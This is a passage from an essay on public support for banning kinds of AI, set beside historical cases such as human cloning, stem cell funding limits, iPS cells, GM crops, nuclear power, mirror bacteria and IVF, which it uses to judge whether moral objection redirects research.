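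The questionnaire mentioned brain emulation, though respondents could easily have missed it. Pauketat and colleagues defined "robots/AIs" at the start of the supplement as intelligent entities built by humans, such as virtual copies of human brains, robots, and computer programs. A ban on sentience in robots and AIs would therefore cover a sentient emulation. But we can't tell from the results how many people were thinking of a copied brain and how many of a robot from a film.

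People may also support a ban on sentient AI out of concern for the AI rather than disgust. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could create artificial consciousness, because it might create new kinds of suffering. In the AIMS data, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38 percent supported legal rights for it.

But concern for machines doesn't seem to explain most of the support for these bans. Pauketat and colleagues averaged each person's answers on the sentience, enhancement and hybrid bans into an index of caution. People with higher scores tended to care less about how AI is treated and to see AI as a greater threat, including as a possible cause of human extinction.

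People who supported bans more strongly also tended to see less of a mind in language models. This fits poorly with the theory that people recoil from machines that seem to have minds, since those who see the most mind in AI should then support bans most. Enthusiasm for AI may explain the pattern, because enthusiasts might both credit chatbots with more understanding and oppose restrictions. A person can also see little mind in today's chatbots but be horrified at the prospect of giving one feelings. Still, the simplest interpretation of these correlations is that some people are wary of AI in general, including machines with feelings, hybrids and superhuman computers.

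### Why mind uploading cannot be ranked with the rest

In the supplement, 59 percent of Americans also opposed mind uploading. Comparing this with the 71 percent who would ban AI-enhanced humans doesn't show that people mind emulation less, because the survey did not propose a ban on uploading. For one question, people placed themselves on a scale between two positions. One was that uploaded people could use fewer resources, escape disease and become more intelligent, and the other was that they would no longer be truly human and would neglect the real world. For the other question, people said whether they agreed with a statement of support for future humans uploading their minds.

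Many people disapprove of adultery without wanting to ban it, and support for a ban on uploading could likewise be well below 59 percent. But habitual agreement could make opposition to uploading look too low, because people who agree with every statement count as supporters of uploading on the second question. On the ban question, the same people count as opponents of AI-enhanced humans. If the 59 percent is the share who disagreed with the statement of support, and 8 percent of people agreed with it out of habit, then about 64 percent of everyone else opposed uploading. The same correction would reduce support for banning AI-enhanced humans to about 68 percent, and most of the difference would disappear.

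The uploading result also differs from the experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, whose participants slightly approved on average. Their story was about one scientist who uploaded himself, while the AIMS questions were about humans in general. Their samples were also less religious. About two-thirds of the participants in the largest study were atheists or agnostics, while only 22 percent of the representative AIMS sample in 2024 reported no religion, agnosticism or atheism. Belief in an afterlife was associated with disapproval in the experiments, so a national sample should be more hostile to uploading.

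### What has changed since 2023

Support for banning sentient AI rose across the main waves, from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in late 2024. The total rise is about twice what chance would explain. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the first two waves, but the survey can't show whether it caused the rise. There is no comparable series for smarter-than-human AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no figures for bans. The comparison between the two groups therefore dates from the middle of 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and far fewer people had used one.

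In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to find respondents. They gave the same survey to a representative sample of 1,099 people from their usual panels and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 57 percent on Prolific, nine points lower than in the representative sample. The Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and less religious, and 64 percent had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the representative sample.

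All the personal characteristics in the researchers' statistical model together explained less than 8 percent of the gap between the samples on an index of caution about sentient AI, so researchers can't easily correct for the gap by reweighting the answers. Psychology experiments that recruit online may therefore understate how many people would support a ban, even when their samples look balanced.

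### Bans when there is another option

Respondents to the AIMS questions could accept or reject a ban, but those who wanted weaker protection from AI could not say so in the same answer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a better test of how committed people are. The institute, which polls people on AI policy, asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

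One of the policies was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters chose the ban by 63 percent to 17 when the only alternative was no regulation, but rejected it by 66 percent to 21 when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres also fell when the alternative included rules for AI, though by less, from 57 to 38 percent.

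In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. In practice, that is close to the temporary ban that only 21 percent chose over standards. The ban used today's systems as its threshold instead of human intelligence, and "until they can demonstrate control" sounds less severe than a ban. But people seem to have wanted assurance of safety, and to have accepted whichever policy appeared to provide it.

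The wording probably increased support for the standards. The institute described them as guardrails to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, and few people would object to either aim. Voters who doubted that companies could meet such standards could express that only by choosing the ban. Even so, the drop is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the 63 percent support for banning smarter-than-human AI in the AIMS supplement is much less firm than it appeared.

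The institute didn't ask about human-like AI, so we don't know whether support for banning hybrids or sentient machines would collapse in the same way. It might hold up better, because safety standards address the worry that a machine will escape control or help a terrorist, but not the belief that it is wrong to create a suffering machine or merge a person with a robot, however well tested the result. People who object on moral grounds would therefore probably still support a ban when standards are available, while those who are only afraid would probably switch to supporting standards.

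If a pollster offered the same forced choice for copied brains, computers made of neurons and ordinary data-centre AI, the share who still preferred a ban would measure moral condemnation much better than the share who agree with a ban on its own. If support for a ban fell to 21 percent for ordinary AI but only to 50 percent for copied brains, for example, the real difference would be far larger than the seven points in the AIMS supplement.

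### From supporting a ban to acting on it

A stated wish for a ban is weak evidence of what people will do. Pauketat and colleagues reported that people would consider donating to an organisation that works to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but the researchers didn't collect any money. Respondents also supported government regulation, even though they trusted governments less than any other part of the AI system they rated, including the companies. Someone who expects the government to botch a ban may tell a pollster they support one and never write to their representative about it.

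Research on who supports bans doesn't close this gap. According to Pauketat's summary of a 2025 analysis of AIMS data, perceived risk and trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems predicted support for both strong and mild measures. The strong measures included bans on data centres and on developing sentient AI. The analysis uses some survey answers to predict others, and it again suggests that people oppose both technologies for much the same reasons.

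In the 2023 supplement, most Americans with a view said they wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI. The United States has since passed no such ban, and companies have continued to build more powerful systems. This is only a rough test, but majority support in a survey was evidently not enough by itself to slow development. Public opinion may still have an effect later, since people can hold an opinion for years before an accident or an election gives them a reason to act on it. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

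The fear could come true only if the public also treated the two kinds of AI differently. A legislature that followed the AIMS results would ban hybrids, sentient machines and smarter-than-human AI together, so researchers displaced from one could not move to another. A seven-point difference in support would matter only if politicians needed about two-thirds support before they acted, and they don't seem to decide that way. They are more likely to weigh how strongly people feel and who would lose money.

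Human-like technology may be more vulnerable to a ban than the survey percentages suggest. Most voters would lose nothing from a ban on robot-human hybrids, because they don't own one or work for a company that makes them. A ban on more powerful AI would threaten large investments and might deprive people of services they already use. Politicians could therefore ban hybrids more easily, even if the public disliked both technologies equally. But because hardly anyone makes hybrids, banning them would free up very little money or talent for other kinds of AI.

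## Human cloning and embryonic stem cells

Human cloning and embryonic stem cell research are the strongest historical evidence that moral objections can slow a technology and redirect its researchers, though cloning is weaker evidence than it first appears. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human, so the bans closed no businesses and freed hardly any researchers for other work. Research on human embryonic stem cells provoked a related controversy but involved far more laboratories, and economists have measured what happened when the US government restricted funding for it. A few years later, researchers found a substitute that many of the objectors could accept.

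### Dolly and the cloning bans

In February 1997, the embryologist Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had taken the nucleus, which holds a cell's genes, from a ewe's udder cell and put it into an egg whose nucleus they had removed. The egg developed as if fertilised, and the lamb was a genetic copy of the ewe. Cohen (2005), in *Stem Cell Pioneers*, recalled that the prospect of a human clone "sent shivers through scientific, political and religious communities".

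Unease about human cloning predated Dolly the sheep. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*, scientists and ethicists were arguing about it in magazines and newspapers by the early 1970s, when biologists had cloned only frogs. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed human cloning, as did Leon Kass, a biochemist who became a bioethicist.

Kass wrote the best-known defence of disgust as a moral guide. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) expanded on testimony he had given to a presidential commission three weeks after the Dolly news, and The New Republic published a magazine version under the same title in June 1997. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib (2009), he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He argued that hardly anyone can fully justify their horror at incest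 between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or at eating human flesh, but nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. Kass thought that people who recoiled from cloning deserved the same trust.

The comparisons show that disgust can be right even when nobody can fully defend it, but not how to recognise when it is wrong. Many people once felt just as certain that interracial marriage was wrong. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. For forecasting backlash, however, whether governments acted on the feeling matters more than whether he was right.

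Many governments restricted human cloning. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks of the announcement. Germany's embryo protection law of 1990 already covered cloning, Japan passed a ban in 2000, and Britain followed in 2001. In August 2001, President George W. Bush chose Kass to head a new bioethics council. That month, Kass and Callahan (2001) complained that the country was arguing about stem cell funding and neglecting the much more important decision on cloning. The US Congress never passed a ban, largely because members who agreed on banning the cloning of babies disagreed about cloning embryos for research.

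The same disagreement divided the United Nations. In March 2005, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on its members to ban every kind of human cloning that was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) counted another 36 countries as absent, so fewer than half of the members voted in favour. Some delegates objected that the declaration covered therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make a cloned embryo to obtain cells for medical treatment and never implant it.

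### What stopped human cloning

The medical risks were good reason to forbid cloning a baby, even for people who felt no repugnance. Wilmut's team put nuclei into 277 eggs to get one lamb. With similar odds, a human project would have needed many women to donate eggs and carry pregnancies. Most of the pregnancies would have failed, and some of the babies might have been born with severe defects. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, the stem cell biologist Yamanaka (2012) called the method's efficiency extremely low and noted how hard it was to apply to primates. Chinese researchers did not clone monkeys this way until 2018, and they used cells from a fetus.

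Few people would have wanted reproductive cloning, either. Most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation, or donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly have appealed to people who could not produce eggs or sperm and refused donors, or who wanted a copy of a particular person, such as a dead child. No industry lost large sums because of the bans, and no large group of patients campaigned against them.

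Therapeutic cloning helps to separate these explanations because it puts no child at risk and several countries, including Britain, allowed it. Even so, nobody obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. Technical difficulty would probably have held back human cloning for well over a decade, even under permissive laws.

Repugnance seems to explain the form of the bans better than it explains the absence of clones. Legislators who cared only about safety could have prohibited cloning until animal experiments went well, much as regulators treat a new drug. Most bans had no such condition, and the UN declaration appealed to dignity. If cloning became safe, those laws would still prohibit it, and we would learn how strong the revulsion is. So far, it has not been tested against a technology that worked well and made money. This weakens Geoffrey Miller's use of cloning as a model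 for how stigma could stop AI.

### The American funding limits of 2001

Embryonic stem cells were a harder test, because many scientists badly wanted to use them. These cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Biologists had grown them from mouse embryos since 1981. In 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin grew them from human embryos, which meant destroying the embryos.

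The mouse cells had caused no comparable controversy in 17 years. The techniques were similar, so the human source of the cells must account for most of the difference. This supports the claim that people condemn the use of human material more than the use of animal material. But the opponents' main objection was that destroying an embryo kills a human being. Someone who believes this can oppose the research without finding the cells disgusting, and can accept human cells that come from an adult's skin.

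Since 1995, Congress had barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos, and Thomson had used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The Clinton administration concluded that the law allowed it to fund work on cells that others had already extracted. It invited proposals in August 2000, but the Bush administration put them on hold when it took office.

On 9 August 2001, Bush announced a compromise. Federal grants could pay for research on existing human embryonic cell lines (populations of cells that keep renewing themselves), but not for creating new lines or studying any created after that date. Scientists could still use private, state or local money without these limits. The policy led to the first federal grants for this research, which reached about $24 million in 2005, out of roughly $550 million for all stem cell research.

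Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. A laboratory that used federal money for the approved lines had to keep its work on newer lines physically and organisationally separate. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, the neuroscientist Fred Gage called the work time-consuming and said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

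### How much research the limits stopped

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from citations, because scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it. They started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had published two months before Bush's announcement. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited each founding paper, separating those whose corresponding author worked in the United States from the rest.

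The American share could have fallen for other reasons, since science was spreading to more countries anyway. For comparison, the researchers made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the government had not restricted it. The techniques differed so much that a laboratory could not easily switch between the two fields.

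The estimate comes from comparing two ratios. Suppose, using invented figures, that American papers on RNA interference grew 80 percent as much as foreign ones after 2001, while American papers on embryonic stem cells grew only 40 percent as much. American stem cell research would then have fallen to half its expected level, because 40 is half of 80. Furman and colleagues made this comparison with a statistical model that adjusted for the calendar year, the age of each founding paper and how often scientists tended to cite it.

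American follow-on research was an estimated 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. It was lowest in 2003, at about 40 percent of the expected level. From 2004 to 2007, the shortfall averaged 29 percent, though by 2007 the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from a full recovery.

The policy announced in August 2001 can't have caused most of that year's decline, because the economists estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print. They attribute the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but that election was settled only in December, which leaves little time even for this explanation. Part of the early gap may have another cause, such as foreign laboratories entering a very young field.

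Furman and colleagues also compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells, instead of RNA interference. In this comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrusted the comparison because scientists could easily move between the fields. But if many Americans had moved from human embryonic cells to other stem cells, American work on those other cells should have risen, making the gap look larger. The result fits better with discouragement that spread to neighbouring research, as Miller's theory of stigma would predict, although citation counts can't show what individual scientists did.

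The recovery came mostly from scientists who found other ways to do the same research. At the 25 leading American universities, output averaged about 33 percent below the expected level but recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions, it averaged 46 percent below and recovered only in part. The leading universities could attract donors. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million in donations by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no shortfall afterwards, while papers by purely American teams had the largest shortfall. State governments also promised money, but the first grants arrived in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

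A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found even less lasting damage. It identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared their authors' locations with the pattern in neighbouring fields. The study classed other countries as flexible or constrained according to their laws and public debates on this research.

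| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Vakili and colleagues concluded that, after a brief lag, the American policy had no significant effect on the total amount of research. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so a steep early fall barely affects a total that runs to 2010. An equal share of world output doesn't prove that the policy did no harm, since the United States had a head start and might otherwise have held a larger share.

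The constrained countries, which included Germany, France and Japan, did much worse. They produced about a quarter of the papers in the two comparison fields but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Restrictions on the research itself seem to have held it back for a decade, whereas scientists could work around a limit on one source of funding.

Much of the American research moved elsewhere. Authors in California wrote 30 percent of the American papers, and output fell in states that offered no funding. American scientists chose partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that they saw American reluctance as an opportunity. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased total funding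 by provoking states, companies and charities to pay.

### Whether moral objections produced the substitute

The alternative came in August 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory at Kyoto University reported that it had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. Yamanaka called them induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells. "Pluripotent" means able to become virtually any cell type.

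Yamanaka had guessed that the genes that keep an embryonic stem cell flexible might restore that flexibility in a mature cell. By 2004, his group had 24 candidate genes, and mice whose cells would survive a certain antibiotic only if they came to resemble embryonic stem cells. His colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi used viruses to insert the genes into connective-tissue cells from these mice. No single gene worked, but when he inserted all 24, several colonies survived. He then left out one gene at a time and found that four were enough. In November 2007, the group reported success with human cells, on the same day as Thomson's team in Wisconsin.

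Supporters of the American limits claimed some of the credit for the discovery. According to ThinkProgress' *Prominent Stem Cell Researcher Praised By Bush*, the White House said that Bush was "encouraging scientific advancement within ethical boundaries". In The Irish Times' *Bush's stem cell stance thoroughly vindicated* (2007), Charles Krauthammer argued that Thomson's moral disquiet, which Bush had forced the country to confront, had helped lead scientists to the discovery. According to First Things' *Now They Tell Us* (2007), Thomson had told a reporter that anyone who was not "at least a little bit uncomfortable" with the embryo research had not thought about it enough. But in *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research*, Leshner and Thomson wrote that the breakthrough had come "despite political restrictions".

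The dates also count against giving Bush much credit. Yamanaka chose his goal around the time he opened his own laboratory in Nara, in December 1999, about twenty months before Bush's announcement, and Japanese public money paid for his work. Japan's own rules are a more plausible influence, since a scientist who can't use embryonic stem cells loses little by looking for an alternative. Proto (2016) dates the country's strict limits on these cells to 2001, but Yamanaka remembered human embryonic stem cell research as "a distant and forbidden world" even before he moved to Nara.

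Yamanaka's own moral concern is better documented than any effect of the law. In a 2007 newspaper profile, he described looking at a human embryo and realising that "there was such a small difference between it and my daughters". In *Ekiden to iPS Cells* (Yamanaka, 2009), he gave the ethics of using embryos as one of two hurdles he wanted to overcome. The other was that a patient's immune system may reject cells from someone else's embryo, whereas it should tolerate cells made from the patient's own skin. In his Nobel lecture he added a career motive. His laboratory was small and new, and he did not want to compete with famous ones that were already turning embryonic stem cells into heart and nerve cells. We can't tell whether he would have made the same choice without the moral motive.

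The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which began to fund Yamanaka in October 2003, also had mixed motives. *Congratulations to Dr. Shinya Yamanaka, winner of the Nobel Prize* (Nakamura, 2012) describes the project as a search for an alternative to embryonic stem cells and their ethical problems. But on the same page Tadamitsu Kishimoto, the immunologist who selected the proposal, says he chose it because it was original and Yamanaka had a good publication record, although some people had said it didn't belong in his programme and most thought the idea interesting but impossible. JST's *Establishing induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells* (2016) recounts how the agency built a national research effort, with larger programmes, after the discovery.

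Moral objections therefore probably hastened the discovery by giving a capable scientist another reason to attempt something few others were trying, but they probably weren't necessary for it. Biologists had known since the 1962 frog experiments that an egg could reset a mature nucleus, and Dolly had shown that this worked in mammals. Somebody would very likely have looked for the genes responsible, if only to avoid immune rejection.

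Stricter rules might even have delayed iPS cells, the substitute for embryonic stem cells. Biologists needed 17 years to get from mouse to human embryonic stem cells, but only about a year to get from mouse to human iPS cells. Yamanaka said his group already knew how to grow such human cells and what they should look like, and could never have made the human version without the earlier work on embryos. A worldwide ban in 1998 would have prevented scientists from gaining that knowledge. According to CBC Network's *Dr. Shinya Yamanaka on Embryos and Little Girls* (2007), he still thought some use of embryos was unavoidable in 2007, because his American laboratory used embryonic cells to check that the new ones behaved properly.

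### What made the substitution work

Researchers adopted iPS cells quickly because the cells could do almost everything they had wanted embryonic stem cells for, and some things better. A laboratory can turn skin or blood cells from a patient with a rare disease into neurons that carry the patient's genes. Hundreds of laboratories were using the method by 2012. Wilmut announced in late 2007 that he would give up his plans to clone human embryos and pursue the Japanese iPS method instead.

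One of the four genes originally used to make the new cells can cause cancer, but Yamanaka's group and others soon found ways to do without it. Making cells separately for each patient also proved too slow and expensive for routine treatment, so Yamanaka planned a bank of cells from donors with common immune types. He estimated that 140 donors could serve up to 90 percent of Japan's population. Donor cells would match patients less closely than cells made from their own bodies, but they still avoided the moral objection to using embryos.

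Treatments took another two decades. On 6 March 2026, Japan approved the first two products made from iPS cells, one for heart disease and one for Parkinson's disease, according to *Japan's R&D and Application Practices* (2026) from AMED, the country's medical research agency. The approvals are conditional and time-limited. The companies have shown that the products are safe and likely to work, but must still confirm that they work.

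A good substitute can also make it easier to restrict the original technology. iPS cells already existed when President Obama lifted the Bush limits in March 2009, and research on both kinds of cell continued. But NIH (2026) has paused approval of new embryonic cell lines and asked for comments by 24 April on how to rely less on embryonic cells. In the announcement, a senior health official cited 20 years of progress with iPS and adult stem cells. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reports that the field's main scientific society opposes the pause. Politicians who favour such a restriction now see much less harm in it than in 2001, when it would have blocked a whole line of medicine.

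Embryonic stem cells had no equivalent before 2006, and American scientists who wanted them mostly found other money or foreign partners. People who wanted to clone babies had no equivalent either, and their projects failed. Researchers moved to a different technology in large numbers only once it did the same job. Whether one kind of AI can do the same job as another depends on what its funders want. An investor who backs brain emulation in the hope of cheap intellectual labour could switch to language models now, but someone who hopes to survive death as an upload could not.

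The move to iPS cells left both science and its critics better off, so redirecting research in response to a moral objection need not lead to a worse result. But this was partly because Yamanaka made meeting the objection part of his goal. He wanted a cell that matched the embryonic one and needed no embryo. An engineer who gives up human neurons because the public finds them repugnant will look for a computer that performs as well without them. Unless the engineer or a funder also made alignment a requirement, it would be only by luck that the resulting system was easier to align.

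## Technologies that break the pattern

Closeness to people does seem to make some technologies more vulnerable to backlash, since human embryonic stem cells caused a controversy that mouse cells had not. But Europeans also fought genetically modified maize for years, and several countries have closed working nuclear power stations, though neither technology resembles a person. Meanwhile, fertility doctors and heart surgeons won acceptance for procedures that handle human embryos and take organs from the dead.

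### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Breeders alter the genes of genetically modified (GM) crops in the laboratory, usually so that the plants can survive a weedkiller or resist insects. The European Union (EU) approved one for planting in October 1998 and then approved no new GM crop or food for more than five years. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece agreed to suspend all applications until stricter rules on safety and labelling took effect. The freeze ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the Commission acted only after national governments had failed to reach a decision.

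Much of Europeans' distrust of GM crops began with scares about other foods. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, mad cow disease and other scares had shaken their confidence in food safety, and approvals of GM crops stopped even though scientists generally agreed that the crops posed no food safety or environmental risks.

Companies could still plant experimental crops during the freeze, but most stopped applying to do so. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 1,687 notifications of field trials between 1991 and 2001. The annual number fell 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, to 61. They attributed this mainly to the freeze, and American trials showed no comparable fall. Field trials are an expensive step towards selling a crop, which takes breeders 8 to 12 years to bring to market, so a company with no prospect of sales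 had little reason to pay for them. In a Commission survey reported in Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003), about 22 percent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling projects.

Some of the work probably went abroad. Multinationals ran 65 percent of the European trials, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, and they could test the same crops in America. In Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*, Menrad warned that more companies would move their research out of the EU the longer the freeze lasted. Joyce Tait, who studied the industry at Edinburgh University, agreed in Mitchell's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), and added that companies would be especially likely to leave if their staff faced public hostility. Geoffrey Miller later predicted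 that stigma would hurt AI companies in this way. Tait and Menrad were forecasting, and neither measured how much investment left. Farmers planted nearly 59 million hectares of GM crops worldwide in 2002, while the EU had little more than 25,000 hectares of maize in Spain.

European shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing genetically modified food. About 77 percent of the modifications in the trials helped the farmer, for example by making weeds easier to kill, and only 18 percent changed the product itself. Because food enters the body, disgust at contamination may have added to the opposition, but that disgust doesn't depend on the technology resembling people. Europeans were more tolerant of gene technology when its uses were closer to people. In a 2002 EU survey that Lheureux and Menrad cite, people widely rejected it in plants but strongly supported it in medicine.

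### Nuclear power

When a country stops building nuclear reactors, it is hard to tell whether the cause was public opposition or cost. The cause is easier to identify when a country closes a working reactor, because construction is most of the cost of nuclear power and the owners have already paid for it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that studies the future of AI, cites American estimates of $29 per megawatt-hour for electricity from an existing plant and $129 to $198 from a new one.

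Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, by majorities of 70 to 80 percent on each of three questions. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima meltdowns, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Fukushima also led to mass protests in Germany. The government there ordered a complete phase-out, and the last plants closed in April 2023. Construction costs can't explain these closures, though they may help explain why Germany started no new reactors after 1982.

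Cost explains more of what happened in the United States. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but the anti-nuclear movement never won a national ban, even after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI Impacts could not determine whether activists pushed for stricter rules to stop construction or whether the regulator had no reason to care about cost.

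The timing also weakens Trevor Klee's argument that Three Mile Island halted American construction. Apart from two reactors begun in 2013, every completed American reactor had been started by 1978, the year before the accident. Recently, even cheap reactors would have faced strong competition from natural gas, which produces electricity for $40 to $70 per megawatt-hour. Construction accounts for about 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. If electricity from a new American plant costs $150 per megawatt-hour, construction accounts for $120 of that and everything else for $30. At Korean prices, construction would cost $30 and the total would be $60.

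Opposition may still have caused some of the high cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. Reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. Opposition and regulation then reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. A technology the public has blocked for twenty years can therefore look like one that failed in the market.

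France used the same technology with the opposite result. Its government turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and reactors now supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. French protesters were much less successful than German ones. Reactors look no less alien in France, so the difference must come mostly from politics and the country's need for energy.

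Germany is also a precedent for the worst part of the fear, that the public will reject one technology and get a more dangerous one. Coal replaced some of the lost nuclear power, though the people who marched against reactors had not intended that. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that closing half of the country's reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. For the same amount of electricity, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power, but the deaths are scattered and the victims can't be identified.

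### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, but according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

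In December 2024, 38 researchers from nine countries said that nobody should build mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. As JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) explains, immune systems recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to recognise the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might fail to recognise them too, so mirror bacteria could spread through soil, crops, animals and people. Several of the researchers had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day.

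The researchers who warned against mirror bacteria were worried about danger, and disgust had little to do with it. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of mirror bacteria, so there was no public backlash. Yet the warning seems to have worked, at least for now. In 2025, two of the researchers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. By then, nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers had signed a similar statement. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) also knew of no active project, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded such work, some of it as recently as 2019.

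Researchers gave up little by forgoing mirror bacteria, however, because nobody could have made one for at least a decade. Chemists can still make single mirror-image proteins, which can't reproduce and may last longer in the body as drugs. But that work also makes a mirror cell easier to build, as the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026. Restraint among experts can also end abruptly. For years, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

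### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) could be expected to provoke revulsion, because doctors fertilise human eggs in a dish, place an embryo in the womb, and often discard other embryos. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that making babies this way was against God's will, and in the 1970s the US government suspended federal funding for the research.

Ethicists writing about IVF discussed safety more than unnaturalness. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the US government, includes LeRoy Walters's survey of the ethical literature on IVF, which ranks twelve issues by how often they were discussed. Risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and unnaturalness ninth. Leon Kass, who later defended repugnance as a guide to judging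 cloning, was among the critics of IVF. Some writers may have felt disgust and argued from risk because it seemed more respectable, but the birth of a healthy baby could undercut that argument.

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup questioned 2,684 Americans between 4 and 7 August. According to Kiefer's *Gallup Brain*, 60 percent favoured the procedure, 28 percent opposed it, and 53 percent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. The wording of the question probably raised support, since people were asked to choose between opposing IVF as "not natural" and favouring it because it would give childless couples a baby.

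Approval of IVF later rose further. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 14 Australian polls that asked about IVF for infertile married couples. Approval was 77 percent in 1981, fell eight points the next year after bad publicity about issues such as discarded embryos, and reached 86 percent in 2001. In May 2024, 82 percent of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. More than a million IVF babies had been born by 2003, and the procedure now accounts for about 2 percent of American births, or almost 100,000 a year, according to RealClearReligion's *Americans Approve Of IVF, But Divided Over Embryo Destruction* (2024).

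The American majority of August 1978 emerged less than two weeks after the birth, too soon for familiarity or regulation to explain it. The sight of a baby and two delighted parents is a better explanation, though the 1969 and 1978 questions differed too much to prove it. Familiarity may account for some of the later rise. By 2003, nearly 2% of Australian babies came from IVF, so many people would have known a family that had used it. Regulation may also have reassured people. Britain began to license clinics under a 1990 law, and Australia introduced specific public funding for IVF the same year.

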